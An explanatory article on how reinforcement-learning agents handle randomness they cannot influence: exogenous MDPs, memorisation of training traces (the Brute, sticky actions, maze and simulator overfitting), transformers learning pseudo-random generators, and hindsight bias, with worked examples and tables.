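# Whether a trained agent generalises to randomness it cannot influence or predict

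## What exogenous randomness is and what generalising over it means

Exogenous randomness consists of random events in an agent's environment whose probabilities do not depend on what the agent does. Standard examples are dice rolls, weather, customer demand and the arrival of jobs at a data centre. A backgammon program, for instance, cannot make a six more likely. These events still have a large effect on how well the agent performs, so it must act well without controlling them or knowing which will come next.

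Agents that learn by trial and error usually practise on simulated or recorded events, and they may meet the same ones thousands of times. A high training score alone therefore does not show whether an agent has learned a rule that works well however random events turn out, or has learned how those particular events turned out. An agent generalises over exogenous randomness when its performance carries over to events it did not train on. This generalisation comes in degrees, because the new events may follow the same probabilities as the training events or different ones.

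### A decision process in two parts

Reinforcement learning trains agents, which are programs that make a series of decisions. At each step, an agent observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. An episode is one complete run, such as one game or one day in a warehouse. Training aims for a high total reward per episode, averaged over chance outcomes.

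The usual mathematical description of an agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. An MDP can describe almost any problem, but it combines all randomness into one set of probabilities, without separating out the part that the agent influences.

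Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, pull the two parts apart. Their main application is a cloud provider that must place customers' virtual machines on physical servers. The state has a system part x, which actions affect, and a sequence of exogenous inputs ξ = (ξ(1), …, ξ(T)), one for each of the T steps of an episode. One complete sequence of this kind is a random trace: all the dice rolls of one game, or all the customer requests of one week. The system part moves by a fixed rule f:

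x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), ξ(t))

At step t, the agent knows x(t) and the inputs up to ξ(t−1), and it chooses its action a(t) before ξ(t) arrives. The distribution of ξ(t) may depend on earlier inputs, just as rain on Monday can make rain on Tuesday more likely, but not on anything the agent has done. The rule f is deterministic and the reward is a fixed function of the same quantities, so all the uncertainty comes from ξ.

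Inventory control is a simple example of this form. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which x is the stock on hand, a is the order, ξ is the demand, and the next stock is max{x + a − ξ, 0}. A shop with 10 units that orders 5 more has 7 left after a demand of 8 and none after a demand of 20. If it had ordered 15, the same demands would have left it with 17 and 5.

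Those last two figures can be calculated without running the shop again. The order did not influence the demand, so the same record of demand can be used to test any other order. Sinclair and colleagues conclude more generally that a stored set of traces can be used to evaluate any policy, regardless of which policy was used when the traces were recorded. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) relies on the same property to train policies by rolling them out against stored historical traces. Liang and colleagues stress that this kind of replay requires knowing f and the reward function.

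The trace must also be visible, and often it is not. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lost sales. If a shop has 15 units in stock on a day when 20 customers each want one, it records 15 sales and nothing about the other five customers.

Exogeneity is usually an approximation. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) treat the net inflow of water into a reservoir as exogenous while the agent controls the release. However, net inflow accounts for evaporation, which depends on the lake's surface area, and the agent's releases can change that area. They accept the assumption for reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. Their other example is a small investor, whose trades do not affect the share price. A pension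 fund selling a large holding would push the price down, but they note that one can sometimes include this effect in the reward and keep the price process itself exogenous.

### Where a random opponent fits

The chance in an opponent's play can be exogenous, even though a good opponent responds to what the agent does. A device from *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) shows how. Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 1/3 and to state B with probability 2/3. Let p be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the next state be A if p ≤ 1/3 and B otherwise. The probabilities are unchanged, and given p the step is deterministic. One can draw all these numbers before the episode starts and use them one at a time.

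A stochastic opponent is a player whose moves come at random from a fixed strategy. For example, a poker player who bluffs one time in three in a certain position behaves exactly like one who privately draws a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and bluffs if p ≤ 1/3. The draw is exogenous because it is independent of the agent, but the opponent's moves in general are not, because they also depend on the position, which the agent's own bets helped bring about. In symbols, the opponent's move is σ(x(t), ξ(t)), where σ is the fixed strategy and ξ(t) is the private draw. Substituting that move into the rules of the game again gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), ξ(t)).

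The difference matters when someone reuses a record of old games, which contains the moves but not the coin flips. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) assembles 43 programs from two tournaments of the early 2000s, and some of the simplest illustrate it. R226BOT plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors whatever its opponent does, so its recorded moves are an exogenous trace and can be replayed against any new agent. COPYBOT always plays the move that beats its opponent's previous one, so a recording of it against one agent doesn't show how it would have played against another. PIBOT derives its moves from the digits of pi, so they involve no chance, and an agent that has memorised the sequence will keep winning.

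Ng and Jordan's rewriting works for any MDP, and Wan and colleagues prove a similar result for problems with finitely many states and actions. Every random process would then qualify as exogenous, but the private numbers may be impossible to recover from experience, and the function f that turns them into events may be unknown. A simulator can replay recorded demand or dice rolls directly, but to replay an opponent's hidden coin flips it also needs the opponent's program.

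### Another use of the word

Some of the literature uses "exogenous" more narrowly. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hiker on a forest trail, where the birds overhead fly in patterns of their own that have no bearing on where the hiker should step. In their model, the exogenous part of the state evolves independently of the agent and does not affect the reward, so the learner has to find out what to ignore. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) builds on a model from the same line of work, for learning from video. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) use an intermediate definition, in which exogenous variables may add to the reward as noise that slows learning. They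 look for conditions under which a learner can separate these variables out.

Two senses of exogenous randomness are easy to confuse because Efroni and colleagues call their model an ExoMDP and Sinclair and colleagues call theirs an Exo-MDP. In the sense used here, the agent does not affect the random events, but they do affect its results. A shop that learned to ignore demand would order badly, which is why Sinclair and colleagues reject filtering out such events.

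### What "cannot be modelled" can mean

People say of dice, markets and opponents alike that nobody can model them. The phrase covers situations with quite different prospects for a learner.

Often the probabilities are unknown, but samples are available. Sinclair and colleagues describe requests for virtual machines that follow regular daily and weekly patterns but vary widely from one moment to the next. The operator does not know the true distribution, but each day's log is a sample from something close to it, and how much an agent can learn from such logs can be answered mathematically.

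With a fair die it is the other way round. Everyone knows the probabilities exactly, and no amount of data helps to predict the next roll. Nor does good play require the prediction. It requires weighing each possible roll by its chance, which an agent can learn to do as well as the game allows. On a computer there is a catch, because simulated dice come from a random number generator that starts from a number, the environment seed. The same seed gives the same stream of numbers, so a simulator that reuses its seeds offers dice that an agent can in fact predict. (The training seed is a different thing: it fixes the randomness of the learning run, such as the starting weights of the agent's neural network.)

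The hardest case is a process with no stable distribution, such as an opponent who changes strategy after losing or a market after a change in the law. Past frequencies may then mislead the agent, which must either infer the change or hedge against it.

### Fixed lists, reactions and foresight

Open-loop behaviour plays out a fixed list of actions whatever the agent observes, while closed-loop behaviour chooses each action based on what the agent has just seen. SWITCHBOT, another program in the rock-paper-scissors collection, shows that closed-loop behaviour can score higher even when the agent has no influence on its opponent. SWITCHBOT never repeats its own last move and picks between the other two with equal chance. After it plays rock, its next move is paper or scissors, so playing scissors wins half the time and draws the other half, for an average of +0.5 if a win counts +1 and a loss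 −1. A closed-loop agent can do this every round after the first. A fixed list averages 0 if SWITCHBOT's opening move is uniformly random, because all three moves are then equally likely in every round when the list is written.

Whether an agent is open-loop or closed-loop does not determine whether it has memorised its training sequence or learned a general policy. If an opponent draws each move independently, the last move carries no information about the next, and a fixed list such as "paper, paper, paper" may be the best reply. A closed-loop agent may use its observations of the opponent only to find its place in a memorised sequence. In a random sequence of 1,000 moves, the last ten are enough to identify nearly every position.

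A policy is non-anticipative if it uses only events it has already observed. Every policy that runs in the real world must be non-anticipative, but training can use later events once they have been recorded. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) consider a program that assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers. The jobs that happen to arrive next can make a sensible assignment look bad or a poor one look good. After each episode, they therefore use the recorded later arrivals to judge each decision fairly, though the policy acts without seeing them. Other researchers let a hypothetical agent see the whole future and use its score, the hindsight optimum, as an upper bound on what a non-anticipative policy can achieve. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) does this and warns that the bound can be quite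 loose.

A memorised policy can satisfy this restriction. Its action in round 40 depends only on the round number, or on the moves already made, so formally it does not look ahead. But if training used a single trace, the round number was enough to determine the next event, and the policy scores as if it could foresee that event. Restricting a policy's inputs cannot prevent this, and only testing on traces the agent has not seen before can reveal it.

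### One game, three tests

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, each round independently of everything before. The agent scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It trains repeatedly on one recorded sequence of 1,000 opponent moves, which for simplicity contains exactly 500 rocks, 250 papers and 250 scissors.

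We can compare three policies. The first has memorised the counter to each recorded move, round by round. The second always plays paper, which is the best single reply to these probabilities. The opponent plays rock half the time, which paper beats, and scissors a quarter of the time, which paper loses to, so this policy averages 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. The third picks uniformly at random and averages 0 against any opponent.

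The memorised policy wins every round on the recording, for an average of +1. With new draws from the same opponent, its list of moves no longer matches the opponent's moves round by round. The list is still 50% paper, 25% scissors and 25% rock, since those were the counters to the recorded moves. Against this opponent paper averages +0.25, scissors −0.25 and rock 0, so the list averages 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about +0.06. This remaining gain comes only from the list's mix of moves, which still reflects how often the opponent plays each move.

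Suppose the opponent then switches to 50% scissors, 25% rock and 25% paper. Paper now averages −0.25, scissors 0, rock +0.25 and the memorised list about −0.06.

| Policy | Recorded sequence | New draws, same probabilities | New draws after the switch to scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised counters | +1 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Uniform random play | 0 | 0 | 0 |
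| Paper, then rock after noticing the switch | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 once it plays rock |

The agent in the bottom row counts the opponent's moves and changes its reply when scissors become common. If it takes 50 of the 1,000 rounds to detect the change, and its old reply scores −0.25 per round until then, its average over the whole match is +0.225.

Each column is a test of a policy. The same-draws test uses the random traces the policy trained on. The new-draws test uses held-out traces, which come from the same probabilities but were not used in training. The changed-probabilities test uses traces from different probabilities, a situation known as distribution shift. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the field's environments along the same lines. Classical benchmarks such as the Atari video games evaluate an agent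 on exactly the environment it trained on. Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, trains agents on 200 levels and tests them on the full range the generator can produce. Moving a controller from a simulator to a real robot is a case of changed probabilities.

Their survey mostly covers levels and tasks, and they deliberately leave ordinary random transitions out of that scheme. They note, however, that one could treat the random seed as a level number, and the recorded sequence in the example is one such level.

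Of the three policies that never adapt, the memorised list scores best on the same draws, playing paper scores best on new draws, and uniform play scores best after the switch. The generalisation gap, the average training score minus the average score on held-out traces, is about 0.94 for the memorised list and 0 for the other two. Kirk and colleagues caution that a policy playing at random also has no gap, so the gap is informative only alongside the score itself.

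The score of the policy that always plays paper fell from +0.25 to −0.25 because its opponent changed, not because the policy had memorised anything. Always playing paper was the best response to the opponent it trained against. A poor result under changed probabilities is therefore not evidence of memorisation unless the same policy has also been tested on new draws from the original probabilities.

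## How an agent comes to memorise a fixed sequence

An agent can memorise a list, like the one in the rock-paper-scissors example, through ordinary trial and error. It tries an action, receives a reward and adjusts its estimate of how good that action is in that situation. Against an opponent who draws a new move every time, playing rock in round 40 sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the estimate settles at the average, which was 0 in that example. If training instead replays one recording in which the opponent's move 40 is scissors, rock wins that round every time and the estimate settles at +1. The learning rule is the same in both cases, and the agent cannot tell from the rewards that it wins because the recording repeats.

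To memorise a fixed sequence, an agent only needs some way to tell round 40 from round 41. A step counter is enough, because a table with one action per step can hold the best reply to the whole sequence. Few agents get an explicit counter, but many observe something that can serve as one, such as a clock on the screen, the score or the moves played so far. An agent that sees the same thing in every round cannot memorise the sequence, and the best it could learn in the rock-paper-scissors example is to play paper every time.

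### How the opening gives the trace away

With many training traces, a step counter no longer helps much, but an agent with memory can narrow down which trace is being replayed. Suppose it must call 100 tosses of a fair coin, one at a time, and sees each result after its call. On fresh tosses, no method does better than 50% on average. But the trainers have recorded N sequences of 100 tosses, and every training episode replays one of them, picked at random. About half the recordings show heads at toss 40, so the toss number is nearly useless. The agent can instead compare the tosses so far with the recordings it has stored and rule out those that differ.

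Take any recording other than the one now playing. Its first toss agrees with the current one with probability 1/2, its first two with probability 1/4, and its first k with probability 1/2^k. There are N − 1 such recordings, so the average number that still match after k tosses is

(N − 1) / 2^k

With N = 1,000 recordings, the expected number that match by chance is about 31 after five tosses, about 1 after ten and about 0.001 after twenty. On a training sequence, the agent guesses for roughly the first ten tosses, gets about half of those wrong, and then calls nearly all of the remaining 90 correctly, so its training accuracy is about 95%. A new sequence will almost certainly match none of the recordings by the twentieth toss, and the agent's accuracy on new sequences is 50%.

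Adding recordings does little to hinder the agent, since each doubling of N means it needs only one more toss to identify the recording. With a million recordings it needs about 20 tosses and still predicts about 90% of the 100 correctly. The amount it has to store grows much faster, from 100,000 tosses to 100 million as N goes from a thousand to a million, and at some point a real neural network runs out of capacity or training time. Short episodes also make memorising less useful. If an episode lasts only ten tosses, a million recordings contain each of the 1,024 possible sequences nearly a thousand times on average, so knowing them all gives the agent almost no help in predicting the next toss.

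Coin tosses identify a trace slowly. Rolls of a fair die identify it faster: after k rolls, an average of (N − 1)/6^k other traces still match, so with 1,000 traces, four rolls leave fewer than one. A starting position measured to several decimal places can identify the trace before the agent acts.

The coin game is also an extreme case because the list is the only thing to learn. Most tasks have a general rule that earns reward too, and whether a learner finds the rule or memorises the list depends on the task, the learner and the number of traces.

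### The Brute and sticky actions

The best-known case of memorising comes from Atari games. Researchers have widely used the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games, to compare learning methods. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that the original console had no source of randomness and that the environment always starts a game in the same state. The same sequence of joystick actions therefore produces the same game, even though the enemies may look unpredictable to a human player.

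Some of the same researchers wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit this. It stores all the games it has played as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action together with the screen and reward that followed, and each node stands for one complete history. Because the game is deterministic, trying a branch once is enough to know what it will always give. After each game the Brute works back from the last node to the root and updates the value of every action on that path:

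q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b), taking the maximum over all next actions b

Here h is the history so far, r is the reward that followed action a, and h′ is the longer history that resulted. Actions the Brute has never tried have a value of minus infinity. The value q is the best total the Brute has found from that point on, so it is a lower bound on the best total possible. In the next game, the Brute follows the best path in its tree but occasionally takes a random action in case another path is better. It does this less often at nodes it has visited many times.

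The Brute shares nothing between branches, so if two different histories lead to identical screens, it has to explore each one separately. It records the screens, but in a deterministic game the actions determine them, so they add no information and the Brute in effect ends up with a fixed list of actions.

Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to catch such programs. At each step, with probability 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. This adds exogenous randomness to every step. It has no effect while an agent keeps holding the joystick to the left, but when the agent changes direction, the change may take effect a step or two late. The chance that 20 changes of direction in a row all take effect immediately is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so a long history hardly ever repeats exactly.

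They ran the Brute with and without sticky actions, alongside two established learning methods. DQN (Deep Q-Network) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. Sarsa is an older method that also learns action values, here from hand-designed descriptions of the shapes on the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 games after 50 million frames of play, with the deterministic score first and the sticky score second.

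| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

A 2015 paper, using a different protocol, found the Brute ahead of the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games. Without sticky actions, the Brute also beat both learning methods, DQN and Sarsa, on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN lost 11% on Asterix and nothing on Space Invaders. Sarsa's score fell by nearly a fifth on both games, so the noise can lower scores even for a method that reacts to the screen.

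Each method in this comparison trained from scratch under sticky actions, so the figures show that the Brute cannot learn in a noisy game, but not what happens to a memorised list when noise is added later. A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, whose results Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing this. It used HyperNEAT, which evolves neural networks over many generations, and compared a memorising version with one trained with random perturbations. On 61 games, the memorising version did significantly worse under several mild kinds of noise, including idle steps at the start, occasional random actions and repeated actions. The randomised version held up better, but it scored lower than the memorising one in deterministic games. The rock-paper-scissors table shows the same pattern.

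Sticky actions soon became common practice. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) switched them on by default in *Dopamine*, a software package for this kind of research. They found that sticky actions usually lower scores, but that Rainbow still outscored DQN, its predecessor.

A memorised sequence can also be a useful step in training. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, which tackles games where rewards are so rare that ordinary agents never find them. It saves promising simulator states, restores them and explores from there, keeping the best action sequence it has found to each place. These sequences are as brittle as the Brute's. In a second phase, Go-Explore uses them as demonstrations to train a policy with sticky actions switched on. In Montezuma's Revenge, the stored sequences reached 24,758 points and the policies trained from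 them averaged 43,791. In Gravitar, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

### Why random starting positions do not prevent it

Before sticky actions were introduced, a common precaution was to vary the start of the game. In one version, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps between 0 and k. In another, it takes over from a position in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues object that the game stays deterministic from that position onwards.

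With k = 30, for example, there are at most 31 different games, so N in the coin calculation is 31. The agent may be able to tell from the opening screens which game is running before it makes a move. A program like the Brute can grow a separate branch of its tree for each start, and Machado and colleagues note that such methods still perform well. In Freeway, idle steps at the start have no effect.

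Random starts block the crudest approach, blindly playing one list of actions from the first frame. They also test the agent in more varied situations, especially when the starting positions come from human games. However, they add randomness only once, at the start of an episode, while sticky actions add it at every step.

### Memorising with open eyes

Sticky actions separate the Brute from agents that react to the screen, but those agents may also have memorised their training set. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using neural-network agents in small grid mazes. The agents collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. A level number is the environment seed and fixes the layout, so the random trace consists of one event, the draw of the maze. The best possible reward is 2.1 in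 every maze.

They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on levels kept out of training. In the simplest type of maze, two kinds of network gave these average rewards:

| Training levels | Training reward, both networks | Test reward, convolutional network | Test reward, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
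| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

All eight training scores are perfect, and the test scores run from worse than nothing to perfect.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues then made the rewards arbitrary to measure how much the agents could memorise. In each training level they flipped the sign of every object's reward with probability 1/2. The level number determined the flips, so a level had the same rewards each time it came up. As in the coin game, knowing the other levels didn't help with a new one, so a high score had to come from memory. With 1,000 training levels, both networks still earned about 2.0 in training, but between −0.2 and −0.1 on test levels. With 10,000, the training reward fell to 1.2 or 1.3, which suggests that the networks were reaching the limit of what they could store.

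They also tested whether added randomness would prevent or reveal memorisation. Starting the agent at a random place in each training maze improved test scores a little, but agents could still fit arbitrary rewards almost perfectly. Adding sticky actions during training made little further difference. Randomness also failed to reveal memorisation, because agents that had trained without it and failed on new mazes still scored highly on their training mazes when tested with sticky actions, random starts or both.

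The Brute stores a list of actions, which a single delayed move can throw out of step. A maze agent can instead memorise which objects in a particular level are worth collecting and choose each step from its current position, so it turns back if a sticky action pushes it one square too far. Its behaviour is both closed-loop and memorised. Sticky actions vary the timing of moves but not the layout, so they do not reveal that an agent has memorised the layout. For the same reason, they would not reveal that an agent had memorised a sequence of dice rolls. Detecting this requires new dice rolls, and Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues accordingly recommend separate training and test sets even for environments that are already noisy.

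Capacity makes memorising possible, but how well a network's structure suits the task affects what it learns from the same levels. The researchers compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so it tends to treat an object the same wherever it stands. This suits the ordinary mazes, where an object does count the same everywhere. A fully connected network has no such built-in tendency. When the researchers enlarged the convolutional network, it fitted 10,000 levels of arbitrary rewards better than the fully connected one (1.6 against 1.3), yet it still did better on new ordinary mazes after 100 training levels (1.4 against 0.9).

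### Simulators that run out of noise

Almost all research on reinforcement learning uses simulators, whose only noise comes from the environment seed. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) argues that if the seed is fixed and training goes on long enough, the learner "will exhaust the noise" and memorisation becomes inevitable.

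The number of training seeds needed to avoid memorisation varied widely between tasks. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball at a box whose position depends on the seed, and scores nearer zero are better. The average score on 100 test seeds was about −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two, −53 after five and −50 after a hundred, so most of the improvement came from the first five seeds. Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, needed about ten. When the researchers gave Thrower five boxes and told the agent which one to hit, a gap between training and test scores remained even with 100 training seeds.

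The form of the observations also mattered. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a clear gap appeared when the agent received screen images, but no gap was visible when it received four numbers describing the cart and the pole. In another task, the agent uncovered a hidden photograph or handwritten digit piece by piece and had to identify it. With handwritten digits, a gap remained after training on 10,000 images.

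Five or ten seeds can be enough to prevent memorisation, even though a program like the Brute could easily memorise ten games. A neural network adjusts one set of weights for all seeds, so a rule that works for all of them can be easier to learn than ten separate solutions. Exploration also helps, because an agent that always starts from the same position still passes through many different states as it tries different actions. In a test that supports this explanation, researchers divided the states into three groups and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random number that depended on the seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the distorted rewards, but those trained on 100 seeds could not memorise all the distortions and learned the true reward instead, as long as some of it was left.

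In these simulated control tasks, the seed mostly sets a starting position or a goal. A warehouse with random demand every day, or a game with a dice roll every turn, has far more randomness per episode, so the low seed counts are not a reliable guide for such tasks.

### Four scenarios or a new one every time

Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) compare reused and fresh scenarios directly in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*. In penetration testing, security specialists probe a computer network for weaknesses with its owner's permission. The agent does this in a simulated network of five to eight machines, about which it knows little at first. It earns most of its reward for gaining access to two designated machines and loses some reward for every action.

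Two agents were trained with the same learning method, each in five runs of one million steps. One agent cycled through four scenarios generated at the start of training, one for each network size. The other trained on a newly generated network in every episode. Both agents kept a record of everything they had observed so far in the episode.

The agent trained on four scenarios converged after about 250,000 steps but did much worse on new networks. The agent trained on fresh scenarios needed the full million steps, and what it learned carried over to new networks. The first agent's training curve gave no sign of its poor generalisation, as it levelled off sooner and varied less than the second agent's.

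An agent can easily identify the trace in this design. There was one scenario per network size, so an agent could identify the scenario from the size, and its running record gave it the memory to act on that. Gathering information reduces reward, so an agent also benefits from recognising a network it has already learned and skipping that step. Simon and colleagues attribute the difference between the two agents to one learning a sequence by heart and the other learning how to act in general.

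Throughout training, certain actions by both agents also failed at random, with probability 0.1 each time. This noise did not stop the first agent from memorising its four networks, just as sticky actions did not stop the maze agents. The experiment compares only two cases, four scenarios and an unlimited supply, so it does not show how many scenarios would have been enough to prevent memorisation.

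### Learning the random number generator itself

Besides learning a general rule or memorising traces, an agent could in principle learn the calculation that produces a simulated die's rolls. It would then predict the rolls for every environment seed, including seeds not used in training.

The simplest widely known generators are linear congruential generators, which multiply the last number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder after division by a third:

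x(t+1) = (a·x(t) + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 7, the sequence runs 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. Odd and even numbers alternate, though the sequence looks irregular. A simulator that counted odd numbers as heads would always alternate heads and tails, so an agent that remembered only the last toss could always predict the next one.

Real generators use much larger numbers and hide such patterns better. Several papers from 2025 test whether transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can still find them. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers can learn to continue sequences from linear congruential generators whose constants a and c did not occur in training, with m as large as 2^32. The model infers what it needs from the preceding numbers. It can also handle an unfamiliar m by first estimating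 it from the sequence. The amount of the sequence it needs grows with m, but more slowly than m does.

Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they scramble their internal state before outputting part of it. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) tests variants with a 16-bit internal state and 8-bit outputs, so a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. One model trained on several variants together predicted the next output with over 90% accuracy after seeing 512 outputs of a new sequence. Models trained on a single variant came close to 100% after seeing 128.

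With fixed constants, a generator with a 16-bit state can produce only 65,536 different sequences, and by the coin calculation 16 tosses would leave about one wrong candidate. The Mersenne Twister, which Python's standard random module uses, has a state of 19,937 bits, so success on a 16-bit state is weak evidence about a generator of its size. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) uses transformers to imitate the Mersenne Twister and to explore predicting it, with outputs cut down to 8, 12 or 16 bits.

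The successful predictors also had conditions that a game-playing agent rarely gets. They were trained to predict the numbers directly, on many sequences from the same family of generators, and at test time they saw a long run of consecutive outputs. A backgammon agent sees each output only after the simulator has reduced it to a number from 1 to 6, and the simulator may use other outputs in between for things the agent never observes. The agent also learns from wins and losses, which give it much less information than the correct next number would. Most agents are therefore very unlikely to learn the generator, but the risk is more realistic where a simulator uses a small or home-made generator and the agent sees its raw output.

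Testing on held-out environment seeds would not expose this kind of learning, because the same algorithm produces the test traces. The tester has to replace the generator, for example with a different algorithm or recorded rolls of real dice, and check whether the agent still scores as well.

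## Why the best choice in hindsight is not the best choice in advance

An agent that memorises a trace learns the actions that were best for that trace. These actions can be a poor guide to new traces, even when the agent has memorised thousands of traces and the new ones follow the same probabilities, because the best action in hindsight often depends on information that nobody has in advance.

### What knowing the future is worth

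The hindsight optimum for a trace ξ is the highest total reward that anyone could have earned with the whole trace known in advance:

H(ξ) = max R(a(1), …, a(T); ξ), taking the maximum over all action sequences

Here R is the total reward for those actions on that trace. A non-anticipative policy also produces some sequence of actions on each trace, so it can never score more than H(ξ). Since this holds on every trace, it also holds on average. If V* is the average score of the best non-anticipative policy, then

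V* ≤ E[H(ξ)]

where E means the average over traces. With a single decision, this comes down to the rule that the mean of a maximum is at least the maximum of the means:

max E[R(a; ξ)] ≤ E[max R(a; ξ)], taking both maxima over actions a

On the left, someone picks one action and uses it on every trace, while on the right they choose an action for each trace after seeing it. The sides are equal only if a single action is best on almost every trace.

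E[H(ξ)] − V* is the value of knowing the future. In the rock-paper-scissors example it is 0.75 per round, the difference in average payoff between winning every round and always playing paper. By playing the memorised list, the agent earned that extra 0.75 in training but lost it on new draws.

The agent lost another 0.19 because its mix of moves, played at the wrong times, does worse than playing paper every time. These losses add up to its generalisation gap of 0.94.

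### Counting wins or averaging results

Sinclair and colleagues give a small example of how large this extra loss can be. A sailor who wants a short trip must choose between two routes before finding out which way the wind blows.

| Wind | Probability | Duration of route 1 | Duration of route 2 | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 49% | 100 | 1 | Route 2 |
| West | 51% | 50 | 51 | Route 1 |
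| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 | |

Suppose a learner labels each day in a log of past winds with the route that would have been quicker, then copies the more common label. Route 1 is quicker on 51% of days, so the learner picks it and averages 74.5, although route 2 averages 26.5. The labels record which route was quicker but not by how much. Route 1 is quicker by 1 when the wind is from the west and slower by 99 when it is from the east.

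More data makes the mistake more certain. East winds may outnumber west winds in a short log, but after 10,000 days there is a 98% chance that west winds are in the majority. Choosing routes in the same proportions as the labels, with route 1 on 51% of days and route 2 on 49%, gives an average of about 51, still nearly twice as long as necessary.

A sailor who knew the wind would take an average of 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 50, or about 26.0, units of time. Foresight therefore saves only half a unit in this problem, but copying the choices of someone with foresight adds 48.

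The remedy is to choose the route with the lower average duration. The learner can calculate both averages by replaying the log for each route, because its choice does not affect the wind. Ordinary trial-and-error learning also averages results. The problem arises when someone trains an agent to imitate solutions that an optimiser computed from the whole trace.

### When averaging is not enough

Averaging works for the sailor because no decisions remain once the wind is known. Suppose instead that an agent can take a sure 0.6 or enter a game where it guesses the result of a fair coin flip, receiving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Entering yields 0.5 on average, so the agent should take the 0.6.

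Suppose a learner rates each option by its average hindsight value. In hindsight, the best play after entering the game is to call whichever side the coin landed on, which always earns 1. Entering therefore has an average hindsight value of 1, so the learner enters and then earns 0.5 on average.

Unlike the sailing problem, the coin game has a second decision, the call, and the hindsight calculation picks the best call for each trace separately. The rating of 1 therefore assumes that the agent bases its call on an event it will not have seen. A correct calculation follows the order in which choices and events happen. When the agent calls, heads and tails are each worth 0.5 on average, so the best call is worth 0.5, which is the value to compare with 0.6.

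Sinclair and colleagues define a quantity, the hindsight bias, that measures this problem. Let Q*(s, a) be the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the best non-anticipative policy. Let Q†(s, a) be the same average when the later actions are the best in hindsight. Q† is never lower than Q*, and the overestimate is

Ω(s, a) = Q†(s, a) − Q*(s, a)

Let a† be the action with the highest Q† and a* the action with the highest Q*. The hindsight bias in situation s is then

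Δ(s) = Ω(s, a†) − Ω(s, a*)

In the coin game, the overestimate is 0.5 for entering and 0 for the sure payment, so the hindsight bias is 0.5. In the sailing problem, the hindsight bias is 0 because Q† and Q* agree for both routes, even though foresight has some value there.

Even a large overestimate doesn't change how actions rank if it is the same for every action. If the agent first chose between rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and then had to play the coin game either way, the hindsight estimates for both options would be 0.5 too high but would still be in the right order.

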